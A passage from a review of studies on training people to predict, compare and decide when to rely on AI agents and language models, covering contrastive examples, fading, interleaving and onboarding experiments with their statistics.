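The complete loop reduced regret by 43% compared with demonstrations alone (p = 0.027). Most of the benefit came from the skateboard task, where regret fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The middle group did not differ significantly from either of the others.

This is good evidence that replacing some demonstrations with tests and corrections helps people predict a robot, at least when the task is hard. It is weaker evidence that modelling the viewer's beliefs helps, because the group with only tests and feedback achieved about 70% of the improvement, and no group received the same extra help without the model. Also, although the median amount people saw was equal, those who struggled in the complete loop received more tests than those who did not.

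Participants' ratings did not show the benefit. The groups gave similar answers when asked whether they understood the robot's strategy. In the skateboard task, participants who were tested without further demonstrations rated the teaching as less usable than those who saw only demonstrations, and several wanted more examples to clear up their confusion. A team that judged its training by trainees' feedback might therefore drop the tests that make it effective.

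### Showing people the wrong path

A teacher can also show viewers a mistake they are likely to make. Mathematics teachers sometimes ask pupils to find and correct the error in a worked solution. In one study with middle-school pupils, the advantage of this exercise appeared only in a later test. Narayan tried this approach with robots, in the study that also recorded how participants explained their predictions. The wrong paths came from participants in the closed-loop study, and for each test Narayan generally chose the mistake that most of them had made.

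The 39 participants took one of three kinds of test between the demonstrations. The 14 people in the control group predicted the robot's path, and 13 others also explained their reasoning. The remaining 12 saw a wrong path, explained what was wrong with it, and then gave and explained the correct one. Thirty people returned for a second test 24 to 36 hours later.

The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. The groups did not differ significantly in correct answers, either immediately (p = 0.53) or after the delay (p = 0.87). The two groups that gave explanations improved slightly between the tests while the control group got worse, which Narayan interprets as better retention. But this difference was not significant either (p = 0.59 for correct answers and p = 0.23 for regret), and with only 8 to 12 people left in each group, it could easily be chance. Narayan estimates that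 such a study needs at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40.

Even a clear result would have left two questions open. People who saw wrong paths also had to explain their answers, so any benefit could have come from explaining. The errors also appeared only in the tests, where participants knew that the path was wrong. Overseers need to learn about real failures, which are part of the system's behaviour, but a wrong path in Narayan's sense is one the robot would never take. A trainee who later remembers the path but not the correction would understand the robot less accurately than before.

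### Where two agents disagree

When someone is choosing between two agents, separate summaries of each agent's most important moments may not show how the two differ. In *I Don't Think So*, Yotam Amitai and Ofra Amir therefore select moments in which the agents would act differently.

Their program runs one agent and asks at every step what the other would do. When the two disagree, it lets the second agent continue on its own for a few steps, records the result, and returns it to the point where they parted. It then repeats the process with the roles reversed. Many disagreements are trivial, as when one car overtakes on the left and the other on the right and both end up in the same place. The program therefore scores a disagreement by the states the agents reach at the end:

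importance = |V(end state of the first agent) − V(end state of the second agent)|.

V is the sum of the two agents' estimates of how good a state is, with each agent's estimates scaled to run from 0 to 1. If the agents rate one end state at 0.9 and 0.8 and the other at 0.3 and 0.2, V is 1.7 for the first and 0.5 for the second, and the score is the difference, 1.2.

This rule finds cases where one agent does worse by both agents' ratings, but it can miss conflicts between their goals. Suppose a fast car and a cautious car each assign 0.9 to their own end state and 0.2 to the other's. Both states then total 1.1, so the score is 0, even though a buyer would want to see this difference. The summary also cannot show mistakes that both agents make.

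In the first of two experiments, 74 people watched agents play Frogger, a game in which a frog must cross a road and a river, and picked the better player. The best agent scored about 110,000 points on average, and the other two scored 55,000 and 50,000. In all three comparisons, people who saw disagreements chose correctly significantly more often than people who saw separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries. Some people in the HIGHLIGHTS group thought the best agent was indecisive, apparently because one clip showed its frog jumping between logs.

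The second experiment used agents driving on a motorway. Its 45 participants saw both kinds of summary and judged, for example, which car gave higher priority to keeping its distance. Disagreement summaries were significantly better in one comparison (p = 0.014), but Amitai and Amir attribute this mostly to an unlucky HIGHLIGHTS summary, in which the car that kept its distance appeared only in the bottom lane. On another question, participants seemed to do worse with disagreement summaries, but the difference was not significant. The method thus helped people see which agent was better, but there is less evidence that it helped them see how the agents differed. Part of the advantage in Frogger may come from the presentation, because only the disagreement summaries showed both agents on screen in the same situation.

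Overseers could use this method when a developer replaces a system they already know. The old version is a reasonable stand-in for what they expect, and their habits would mislead them wherever the new version behaves differently. For a language-model agent, a team would have to compare actions, such as deleting a file or sending a message, because two versions will almost never produce identical text.

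A short verbal explanation can make a contrast clearer. In *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (Chen, Boggess and Feng, 2020), 100 people rated explanations of a robot's route. They felt they understood a move better when the explanation also said that it led to the shortest route than when it only named the move. Explaining only the critical moves saved time but lowered these ratings. The study did not test whether any of the explanations helped people predict what the robot would do.

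### What it costs to model a viewer

An organisation might object that modelling each viewer's beliefs takes more effort than showing more examples. The programs for the delivery robot need a known reward, a short list of features, and a way to calculate the robot's path for every belief a viewer might hold. None of these is available for a typical language-model agent. The studies also don't show whether more examples would work as well. Lee and colleagues kept the median number of demonstrations and tests equal, so they did not test whether twice as many ordinary demonstrations would have worked as well as the complete loop.

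Showing more examples also takes more of the viewers' time. Suppose a reviewer would wrongly predict the agent's behaviour in 2% of its logs. If the reviewer picked logs at random, on average one in 50 would be surprising, and reading 50 logs takes more than eight hours at ten minutes each. If a third of the logs were surprising, random selection would work nearly as well as careful selection, and it would not be worth building a model to choose the logs.

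Modeling a team as a group takes less effort than modeling each member. Jayaraman, Steinfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive group machine teaching for human group inverse reinforcement learning*, combine what the members know into a shared description and choose demonstrations for the whole team. However, a shared description can hide a misunderstanding that only one member has.

A team can also find out what people expect without a formula, by asking them to predict the agent's next action before they see it. Each wrong prediction identifies a case worth discussing, and the agent's actual action serves as a demonstration that contrasts with what the person expected. The most common wrong predictions from the first few trainees can guide the choice of examples for later trainees, much as Narayan reused earlier participants' mistakes.

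## Near-identical pairs and the order of examples: when contrast helps and when it confuses

Idealised training keeps examples away from the decision boundary. Teachers, however, often recommend showing two cases that differ only in the feature that decides the verdict. Such cases can lie very close to the boundary. Suppose a language model has to summarise a company's annual report. One summary reads "Revenue rose by 4%, and the company opened two offices." Another reads "Revenue rose by 4% because the company opened two offices." If the report gives no reason for the rise, the second summary makes an unsupported claim and fails. Each summary is a contrastive case for the other, and together they show a trainee that one word can decide the verdict.

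Whether such a pair helps may depend on three things that are easy to confuse:

- **Distance from the boundary** is how much the cases differ in the decisive respect. A summary that added "and will soon merge with its largest rival" could match the first one in everything else and still be an obvious failure. Two cases can therefore be nearly identical and yet lie far from the boundary.
- **Display** is whether people see both cases at once or have to remember one while they look at the other.
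- **Order** is which cases come first, and whether cases from different categories alternate.

In the Clump-Near set, distances were short and the lines were shown one after another. People learned badly from it, even though 97% of participants could tell such lines apart when they saw them side by side.

### Starting with exaggerated differences

Examples close to the boundary can also confuse people when the cases have several features. In *Teaching Classification Boundaries to Humans*, Basu and Christensen (2013) taught people to sort drawings of mushrooms into safe and poisonous. In a pilot experiment with three features, 13 people saw only the mushrooms nearest the boundary. They got 53.6% of the test right, hardly better than guessing, compared with 71.7% after training on random examples (p = 0.001). They also complained that the training was frustrating and confusing.

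One remedy is to begin with exaggerated differences and make them smaller as training goes on, a method known as fading. Pashler and Mozer tested it in seven experiments in *When does fading enhance perceptual category learning?*. In the first four, one group trained with fading, while the other practised on small differences throughout. Each person had 480 training trials with feedback, then 160 test trials on the small differences.

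| Task | What varied | Advantage of fading on the test, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Short or long tones | duration only | 1.7 |
| Short or long lines, difficulty adjusted to the learner | length only | −3.2 |
| Short or long lines, fixed schedule | length only | 1.0 |
| Two kinds of cartoon demon | horn height and several irrelevant features | 20.1 |

None of the first three differences was significant. The fourth was very large (d = 2.58, so the groups' averages were 2.58 standard deviations apart). The horns differed by the same amounts as the lines in the second experiment, but the demons also varied in eye size, head lightness and whether they had a nose. People who practised only on small differences scored 49.0% on the test, so they had learned nothing. In a follow-up, Pashler and Mozer made the small difference 2.5 times as large so that this group could learn something,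 and fading still helped. Fading also helped at first when people had to judge the saturation of colours and ignore hue and brightness, but the benefit disappeared once feedback stopped.

Exaggeration seems to help people discover which feature matters. It did little for people who already knew the feature and only had to make a finer distinction. In the line-sorting experiment by Patil and colleagues, people did learn more from clearly short and long lines, even though only length varied. Differences in testing may explain this. Patil and colleagues tested lines of every length after just 20 examples, while Pashler and Mozer tested only lengths close to the boundary, on which one group had already practised hundreds of times. The low-capacity model that Patil and colleagues used also predicts that examples near the boundary prepare people better for test cases near it.

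Basu and Christensen then compared random selection with four other ways of choosing examples, using mushrooms with four features. Each of the 54 people who finished the study learned one boundary from random examples and another from examples chosen by one of the four methods, with 30 training examples and 20 test examples each time. Three of the methods showed a coloured square that marked each example as easy or hard. Two of them used a program that estimated from people's answers which kinds of mushroom they had not yet mastered, and chose more of those.

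| Method | People | Change from random, in percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples with difficulty marked | 13 | −9 | 0.12 |
| Kinds not yet mastered | 14 | −5 | 0.43 |
| Easy to hard, with difficulty marked | 16 | +8 | 0.08 |
| Easy to hard, kinds not yet mastered, with difficulty marked | 11 | +12 | 0.007 |

Only the last result would remain significant under a strict correction for four comparisons, which requires a p-value below 0.0125. It comes from 11 people, and 36 of the 90 who signed up did not complete the study, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The program that looked for unmastered kinds probably helped here because a limit on difficulty constrained its choices early in training. Without the limit, it drifted towards the hardest examples, and people trained that way did worse on the easiest test items. A team that gives trainees more of whatever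 they get wrong could have the same problem, because the cases people get wrong tend to be the ones closest to the boundary.

### Comparing cases and then explaining them

*A Time for Telling* (Schwartz and Bransford, 1998) makes the best-known case for contrast in education. It argues that beginners miss distinctions that experts take for granted. For example, most people can picture a dressmaker cutting cloth with scissors but do not know that the scissors have one larger finger hole for a steadier grip. Someone who compares several kinds of scissors side by side will notice the larger hole and can then learn what it is for.

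Schwartz and Bransford tested this in three studies with college students. The students looked for patterns in simplified data from classic psychology experiments on memory, and then heard a lecture or read a text about the principles behind them. About a week later, they had to predict the results of a new experiment. Their predictions were more accurate than those of students who:

- read a description of the differences between the cases and then heard the lecture
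- summarised a relevant text and then heard the lecture
- analysed the cases twice but heard no lecture.

The last comparison matters most for pairs of examples. People who find a difference on their own may not understand why it is important, so somebody has to tell them. When they are told may also matter. In a later study with 128 adolescents learning physics, Schwartz gave two groups the same contrasting cases but explained the concepts to one group beforehand and to the other afterwards. Both groups used the formulas equally well, but hearing the explanation first could get in the way of learning the underlying structure. *Effects of Comparing Contrasting Cases and Inventing on Learning* cautions that a prompt to compare complex cases may not be enough for learners to spot the relevant differences.

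None of these studies shows that the cases must be nearly identical. *A Time for Telling* did not also have students analyse cases that differed in many respects at once, so the benefit may have come from comparing the cases rather than from how closely they matched.

Direct evidence for side-by-side display is also limited. *Similarity matters* (Brunmair and Richter, 2019), a meta-analysis of studies on the order of examples, describes some earlier experiments in which people learned more when they saw two items at once, and another in which it made no difference. The evidence on timing is clearer. Alternating between categories had a large benefit when each item immediately followed the last (0.73 standard deviations), but a small and non-significant one when 10 or 30 seconds passed in between (0.22). Only a few studies varied the gap, but the result makes sense if people have to hold one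 case in mind to compare it with the next.

### Mixing categories or keeping them together

A trainer can show all the examples of one category before moving on to the next, which psychologists call blocking, or alternate between categories, which they call interleaving. In a typical experiment, Kornell and Bjork showed people six paintings by each of 12 artists, for three seconds apiece. They blocked some artists' paintings and interleaved the others, then asked people to identify the artists of new paintings. People did better for the artists whose work had been interleaved.

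Brunmair and Richter combined 238 results from 59 papers and 8,466 participants. On average, interleaving improved test results by 0.42 standard deviations, so a typical person who saw mixed examples did better than about two thirds of those who saw blocked ones. But the average hides large differences between materials:

| Material | Advantage of interleaving, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Paintings | 0.67 |
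| Photographs | 0.35 |
| Mathematical tasks | 0.34 |
| Expository texts | not significant |
| Words | −0.39 |

With words, blocking was better. In one such study, people had to learn concepts such as "is loud" or "lives underground" from words that had little else in common. Carvalho and Goldstone may have an explanation for the reversal. They propose that alternating between categories draws attention to how items differ, while seeing one category at a time draws attention to what its members share. Mixing should therefore help when the categories look alike, and blocking should help when the members of a category look so different that it is hard to find what they have in common.

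The meta-analysis supports the first half of this account, since interleaving helped more when the categories were similar to each other. Support for the second half is less clear. Interleaving also helped more when the members of each category differed from one another, which Brunmair and Richter count as support, but in their introduction they had derived the opposite prediction from the same account. They also found signs that small or negative results were missing from the published literature. Correcting for this lowers the average benefit to 0.29 standard deviations, although the problem seems to be limited to studies with artificial pictures.

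Most outputs of language models are text, for which the evidence is weakest, so overseers should not expect the benefit found with paintings. Carvalho and Goldstone's account still suggests that the best order depends on how similar the examples are. Summaries with and without an unsupported claim look very similar, so a trainer should mix them. Flattery can appear in medical advice, a code review or feedback on a poem, so trainees may need to see several examples of it in a row to recognise what they share, before the trainer mixes them with acceptable answers.

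### A sequence that made training harder

Sen, Patel and colleagues, in *Machine Beats Human at Sequencing Visuals for Perceptual-Fluency Practice*, used a program to choose the order of practice examples. The task was to judge whether two chemistry diagrams showed the same molecule. One was a Lewis structure, which shows atoms as letters and electrons as dots, and the other was a space-filling model made of coloured spheres.

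The researchers modelled the learner with a small neural network adapted to resemble a person. Before training, they gave it enough practice to match what people already knew. After each problem, the network reviewed that problem and a limited number of earlier ones. The researchers adjusted its settings until its average error came close to that of chemistry students in a pilot study. The version that fitted best kept only two earlier problems in memory.

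The program started from a sequence of 60 problems by an expert on perceptual learning. It tried up to 500 replacements for one problem at a time, and kept a change if the network then made fewer errors on test problems. In the main experiment, 325 people on Mechanical Turk trained with the resulting sequence, the expert's original or a random one. None of the molecules in the test had appeared in training.

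| Sequence | Before training | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed with the learner model | 69.5% | 63.9% | 74.7% |
| Expert-made | 71.3% | 72.4% | 71.7% |
| Random | 69.4% | 70.3% | 71.1% |

People shown the computed sequence made the most mistakes in training but did best on the final test. Both differences on that test were significant (p < 0.05) but small, at three to four percentage points. The paper reports effect sizes of about 0.15 standard deviations, though its averages and standard errors imply roughly 0.3.

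The expert had used contrasting cases, arranging consecutive problems to bring out meaningful features such as the colour of the spheres. This sequence worked no better than the random one (p = 0.96). Contrast that makes sense to an expert may not help a beginner, at least when the problems appear one after another and nobody explains them. But the study tested only one expert-made sequence and one computed one, and another expert might have made a better one. Because the program replaced problems as well as reordering them, the results also do not show how much order matters by itself.

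Sen and colleagues interpret their finding as a desirable difficulty, meaning training that lowers performance at the time but improves later learning. This is plausible, but the difficulty may not have caused the improvement. The program searched for problems that reduced the network's errors, and these may have happened to be harder than average. The test also came straight after training, whereas desirable difficulties are supposed to help mainly in the long term.

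In any case, ease during training is a poor guide to learning. The experiments on order show every kind of relationship between the two:

| Material | Easier in training | Better on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Tones and lines | fading | no significant difference |
| Demons | fading | fading |
| Mushrooms | easy to hard, kinds not yet mastered | easy to hard, kinds not yet mastered |
| Molecules | expert-made or random sequence | computed sequence |

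For the mushrooms, "easier" refers to what people said afterwards, and for the other materials to how many answers they got right. How well someone does in training depends on what they have learned, but also on how hard the examples are and what they have just seen. In Pashler and Mozer's experiment with tones, the program made the difference larger after every mistake, which kept people about 80% correct whether or not they were learning. Similarly, someone who has just seen five flattering answers in a row can label the sixth correctly without understanding what flattery is.

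Struggling doesn't prove that people are learning either, since those who practised only on small differences between demons struggled throughout and learned nothing. To find out which training works, a team has to test people afterwards on new cases, without feedback.

### Contrasting the right answer with a likely mistake

A trainer can also contrast the correct answer with the one a trainee would probably have given. Some of the agent demonstrations in the previous section used viewers' expectations in this way. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to written advice from an AI system and measured how well people performed without that advice.

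The 628 participants chose the best of seven types of exercise for fictional people. One was Natalie, who is 62, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes indoor group activities. The AI system recommended pilates. An ordinary explanation listed everything in favour of pilates, including that Natalie could do it indoors and in a group. The contrastive explanation was that many people would choose resistance training, which may be better for building muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility. It left out what the two options had in common.

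Buçinca and colleagues predicted what people would choose by fitting a simple model to the answers of earlier participants who had received no help. One comparison group saw contrasts with a randomly chosen exercise, and another answered first and then saw a contrast with their own choice. Everyone completed five tasks alone, 14 with the help assigned to their group (one group received none), and five more alone.

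| Help during the 14 tasks | Correct afterwards, without help | How competent people felt |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast with the predicted mistake | 47% | higher |
| Contrast with the person's own answer | 43% | lower |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | higher |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | higher |
| None | 32% | lower |

The scores are adjusted for how well people did at the start. People learned significantly more from contrasts with the predicted mistake than from ordinary explanations (p = 0.02, d = 0.35), a gain of 0.4 correct answers per person on a five-question test. The advantage over random contrasts was only marginally significant (p = 0.09), perhaps because even a random exercise usually suited the person in some way. It is therefore fairly well established that this kind of contrast helped, but less certain that the contrast has to anticipate the person's mistake.

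The comparison with the group that had no help is less reliable. The researchers excluded people who scored below 20% with AI advice but describe no such rule for people without it, which could make the advice look more useful than it was. This does not affect the comparison between the two kinds of explanation.

How competent people felt was unrelated to how much they had learned. Those who saw their own answers criticised felt less competent, but their test scores did not differ significantly from those of the best group.

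Contrast did not help people notice when the system was wrong. When it recommended the wrong exercise, 58% of answers followed the advice, whether the explanation was ordinary or contrasted the advice with a predicted mistake. The study's design may partly explain this, because the alternative in these contrasts was also wrong, and usually worse than the system's choice. A contrast's usefulness to overseers depends on whether the verdict it supports is correct, so people should check the verdicts before using such pairs in training.

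### Two summaries that differ in one claim

These experiments used lines, demons, mushrooms and exercise plans, not pairs of language-model outputs, so any advice for overseers has to extrapolate from them. The two summaries of the annual report can illustrate what the results suggest.

The pair with "and" and "because" would be a poor first example. A trainee who does not yet know that the verdict depends on support in the source might look at length, tone or grammar instead, much as people did not know to look at the demons' horns. It would be better to start with the summary that invents a merger, paired with one that does not. This pair also differs in a single claim, but the failure is obvious. The trainer can then move on to a wrong figure, then to an unsupported "because". A trainee who already checks every claim against its source can start with the subtle pair, since fading gave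 no advantage to people who knew what to look for.

Trainees should see the two summaries together, along with the relevant passage of the report, so that they don't have to remember one while reading the other. They should first try to find the difference themselves and decide whether it matters. The trainer then explains that the report mentions both the revenue and the offices but does not connect them. If trainees can't find the difference, the trainer should point it out, because the exercise is meant to teach them what counts as support, not how to spot a changed word.

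The pairs also need to vary. If every unsupported claim in the set concerns a cause, trainees may learn to distrust the word "because" and miss an invented date. The set should include some summaries that use "because" where the source supports it. For the subtle pairs, a trainer can use failures that earlier trainees accepted when they judged single summaries.

Finally, the test should use pairs only if the job does. A rater who compares two answers to the same question may well see two that differ in one claim, but a reviewer who reads one summary at a time has no second version to show that "because" could have been "and". After the pairs, that reviewer needs practice with single summaries and then a test on new ones, ideally some days later.

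## Teaching people when to rely on an AI system

A reviewer who can tell a supported claim from an unsupported one still has to choose which summaries to check closely, because there is rarely time to check them all. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked experts in psychology and computer science to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often checked the tests one by one, which they found frustrating and ineffective. Their experience was better when they used what they knew about the system's strengths and weaknesses to look for points it should not have awarded.

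Examples can give overseers this understanding, but they can also lead people to rely on a system too much or too little. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output or handing over a task that the system should not do. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring correct help. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish over-reliance from trust, because people may also rely on a system to save time or effort.

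*Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures over-reliance and under-reliance in cases where a person's first answer differs from the AI system's. Over-reliance is how often the person switches to the system's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance is how often they fail to switch when it is right. An example that only makes people more trusting will reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance, so good training has to change what people do in some cases and not in others.

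### A lesson with a neighbourhood

In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) developed a program that selects examples to teach people when to rely on an AI system. They model the learner as someone who decides, case by case, whether to use the system's answer or their own. The learner starts with a prior rule, such as using the system's answer whenever they feel unsure. Each example then teaches them either to use the system's answer or to answer themselves in all sufficiently similar cases, which form the example's neighbourhood.

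In a new case z, the person considers the examples whose neighbourhoods include z and calculates

Σ rᵢ K(z, zᵢ) / Σ K(z, zᵢ).

Here K(z, zᵢ) is the similarity between the new case and example i, and rᵢ is 1 if the lesson was to use the AI and 0 otherwise. The person uses the AI's answer if the result is above one half. If no neighbourhood includes the case, the prior rule applies. Like the exemplar model of people sorting lines, this model assumes that people decide by recalling similar cases.

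Suppose a clerk and an AI system both check expense claims, half with printed receipts and half with handwritten ones. The table shows how many mistakes the clerk would make in 100 claims of each kind.

| What the clerk does | Printed | Handwritten | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always decides alone | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Always accepts the AI's verdict | 5 | 40 | 45 |
| Accepts it for printed receipts only | 5 | 10 | 15 |

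If the clerk's prior rule is to decide alone, an example with a printed receipt and the lesson "use the AI" reduces the total from 30 to 15. An example with a handwritten receipt and the lesson "decide yourself" changes nothing, because the clerk already does that. For a clerk who always accepts the AI's verdict, the handwritten receipt is the useful example and reduces the total from 45 to 15.

This assumes that the clerk applies each lesson only to the cases it fits. If the clerk who used to decide alone also starts accepting the AI's verdict on half of the handwritten receipts, the clerk will make 20 mistakes on those 50 claims instead of 5. That brings the total back to 30, so the training has achieved nothing. If the clerk accepts the verdict on all of them, the total rises to 45. The handwritten receipt is therefore worth showing, even though it teaches what the clerk already did before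 training, because it keeps the clerk from applying the other lesson to handwritten receipts.

The program chooses examples greedily. At each step, it considers every available example with neighbourhoods of different sizes and adds the example and size that most reduce the expected mistakes of the person and the AI together. It can also require that the same decision be best for every case in a neighbourhood. With this requirement, the greedy set achieves at least 63% of the reduction possible with a set of the same size, provided people learn as the model assumes.

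The program works best if it knows where the person makes mistakes. Mozannar and colleagues simulated learners who saw 30 examples and compared them with someone who always made the better choice. When the program had full information, the learners' accuracy was 6.4 percentage points below this ideal. The gap was 6.9 points if the program did not know their prior rule, but 13.5 if it did not know where they made mistakes. It was 16.7 points without any training. An organisation should therefore test how well its overseers do alone before it chooses examples for them. The prior rule probably matters more in a short course, because fewer examples replace less of it.

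### Nine examples and half the right lessons

Mozannar and colleagues tested the method on 150 people from Mechanical Turk, who answered questions about Wikipedia passages on 11 topics, such as music and football. The AI was simulated, and was always right on some topics and always wrong on the others. The researchers had first analysed a real question-answering model, but found only a few small groups of cases in which it tended to fail. Simulating the AI let them check whether people had learned the right lesson.

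One group of 50 trained on nine examples chosen by the program. After answering each question, they saw the correct answer and the AI's answer. They then saw two similar passages with opposite lessons, to show where the neighbourhood ended, and ten words typical of the neighbourhood. Finally, they wrote the lesson in their own words. A second group saw 18 examples chosen with LIME, a method that highlights the words that most influence a model's answer. The remaining 50 people had no training.

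Everyone then answered 15 new questions, and the AI was wrong on eight of them. The untrained group saw the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it, while the trained groups had to decide without seeing it, based on what they had learned. The scores measure how closely an answer's wording matched the correct answer, with 100 for a perfect match. The AI alone scored 46.7.

| Questions | Examples chosen by the program | Examples chosen with LIME | No training, AI's answer visible |
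|---|---|---|---|
| All | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Those people answered themselves | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Those they left to the AI | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |

Training with the chosen examples made almost no difference overall. Trained people did better than untrained people on questions they answered themselves and worse on those they left to the AI, and both differences were significant. The study does not show an overall benefit from training, but it may understate the benefit because the untrained group could see the AI's answers.

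The comparison with LIME is fairer, because neither group saw the AI's answers in the test. It still does not isolate the effect of the choice of examples, because the LIME group saw neither the pairs of passages nor the typical words. No group trained on randomly chosen examples. In this study, the program chose its examples without knowing where people made mistakes, and it had performed worse in simulation without that information.

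The lessons people wrote down help to explain the result. Only 25 of the 50 people who trained on the program's examples described the right lessons. Others wrote lessons that were too broad or too narrow, for example that the AI was good at questions about "people" when it was good only at those about musicians. Those with accurate lessons scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the rest (p = 0.01). The comparison was not randomised, and people who read more carefully may have both described the lessons better and scored higher. In the LIME group, only 14 people described the right lessons.

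### Describing the regions in words

If half of the trainees cannot put the lesson into words, a program could do it for them. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that finds regions of similar cases and describes them automatically. Onboarding here means training people before they start working with a system.

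The program starts with records of how people use the AI without training. It represents each case as a point in a space where similar cases lie close together, and looks for regions in which a different decision about using the AI would prevent mistakes. A language model then describes each region:

1. It receives descriptions of 15 cases inside the region and five outside, and writes a summary that separates them.
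2. The program finds the case outside the region that best fits the summary, and the case inside that fits it worst.
3. The language model revises the summary to deal with these counterexamples, and the process repeats.

The first summary of one region of road photographs described motorways at night in various weather. The program then found a photograph outside the region that showed a street full of cars at night, and the language model added that the road was uncongested. In another test, a version of the method given no cases from outside the region described a set of apple photographs as "fruit", while the full method described it as "apple".

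However, the regions may be wrong. Mozannar and colleagues tested the program on simulated data and scored how well its regions matched the known ones, with 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect match. The program scored between 0.02 and 0.17 on three datasets. A clear description can therefore make people too confident in a poorly placed boundary.

The researchers then tested the onboarding on people. In one task, participants decided whether a blurred road photograph contained a traffic light, with help from an image-recognition model. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model from 2023. During onboarding, participants answered an example from each region and saw whether they and the AI were right. They then read the region's description and looked at more cases from it. They repeated the examples they had got wrong.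 Some participants also received recommendations during the test about when to use the AI. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Condition | Traffic lights | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| Person alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| Person with AI, no onboarding | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| Person with AI, after onboarding | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| Onboarding and recommendations | 79.9 | 73.7 |
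| Recommendations only | 81.4 | 69.8 |

For traffic lights, onboarding improved accuracy by 5.4 percentage points over using the AI without it (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests). Each condition had 50 people, who each judged 20 photographs. Another group had a simpler onboarding, which gave feedback on examples from regions found by an older method but included no descriptions. This group got 80.4% right, which was not significantly better than no onboarding, and Mozannar and colleagues conclude that practice alone does not explain the benefit of their method. But the two kinds of onboarding differed by only 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.4 points in each group. That difference could easily be chance, so it is uncertain how much the descriptions added.

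Onboarding made no difference on the multiple-choice questions, and the researchers suggest this was because there was little left to teach. The language model was about 20 percentage points more accurate than people, so using its answer was usually best, and its explanations sometimes showed that an answer was uncertain. People without onboarding had also read a card with the AI's average accuracy and its accuracy on particular kinds of case. Recommendations alone seemed to make people less accurate, but the effect was not significant after correction (p = 0.101).

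These results suggest that onboarding helps most when the person and the AI are about equally good overall but fail in different cases. When one is much better in almost all cases, telling the person so in one sentence may be enough.

### What people infer from one answer

Most people learn about a language model from whatever answers they happen to see. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how far people generalise from these answers. It defines the human generalisation function as a person's belief, after seeing how a model answered one question, about whether it will answer another correctly.

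In their survey, people estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 responses on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logical puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change it, and used more of them in the survey.

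BERT could predict fairly well which answers would change people's beliefs. Given one pair of questions where the first answer changed people's beliefs about the second and one pair where it did not, BERT ranked them correctly 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a baseline that used only whether the first answer was right. BERT predicted that a wrong answer had a 46% chance of changing someone's belief about a random other question, compared with 32% for a right answer. This difference reflected a pattern in the survey. For example, a wrong answer to a simple question about colours would make people doubt the model's ability in chemistry, but a right answer would hardly affect their view.

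A stronger model can serve people worse if its abilities do not follow the pattern they expect. Suppose there are ten questions each on arithmetic, basic calculus and advanced calculus. Model A can answer only the arithmetic questions, and a user who realises this asks it only those and gets ten right answers. Model B can also answer the advanced calculus questions but not the basic ones. A user who sees it solve an advanced problem may trust it with all 30 questions and get ten wrong answers.

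To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues compared eight models' answers with people's expectations. They gave each question a score of

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if not, and b is the person's belief that it will. The weight α determines how much wrong answers count. An α of 1 represents a user who relies on a model when they are at least 50% sure of it, and an α of 99 represents one who needs to be 99% sure. The researchers then scaled the average so that 1 is the best possible result. The table shows four of the models.

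| Model | User who needs 50% confidence | User who needs 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 was the best of the eight models for the less demanding user and the worst for the most demanding one. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

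The evidence for this is weaker than the reversal suggests. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people are in a model's wrong answers. The gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca means people would be only one or two percentage points more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers than in Alpaca's. Such a small gap could be noise, because the scores come from 500 random pairs of questions and use beliefs predicted by BERT. Because of the scaling, the score also doesn't depend on how many wrong answers a model gives. A model that is wrong 20 times in 100 can score worse than one that is wrong 60 times, if people are slightly more confident in its wrong answers.

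A better model might also score worse here because its answers are more often right. People are then more likely to have just seen a success, which raises their confidence in the next answer whether or not it is right. The same could happen to an overseer who reads a long run of good outputs.

All eight models date from 2023 or earlier. Newer ones make far fewer mistakes on such questions, so the scores do not apply to current systems. Vafa and colleagues also expect people's generalisations to change as they get to know language models better.

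### Human ideas of what is difficult

People often assume that a system that can do hard tasks can also do easy ones. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes a study by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people judged how difficult tasks were for a language model by human standards, which did not fit it. Participants in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly expected an AI system that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

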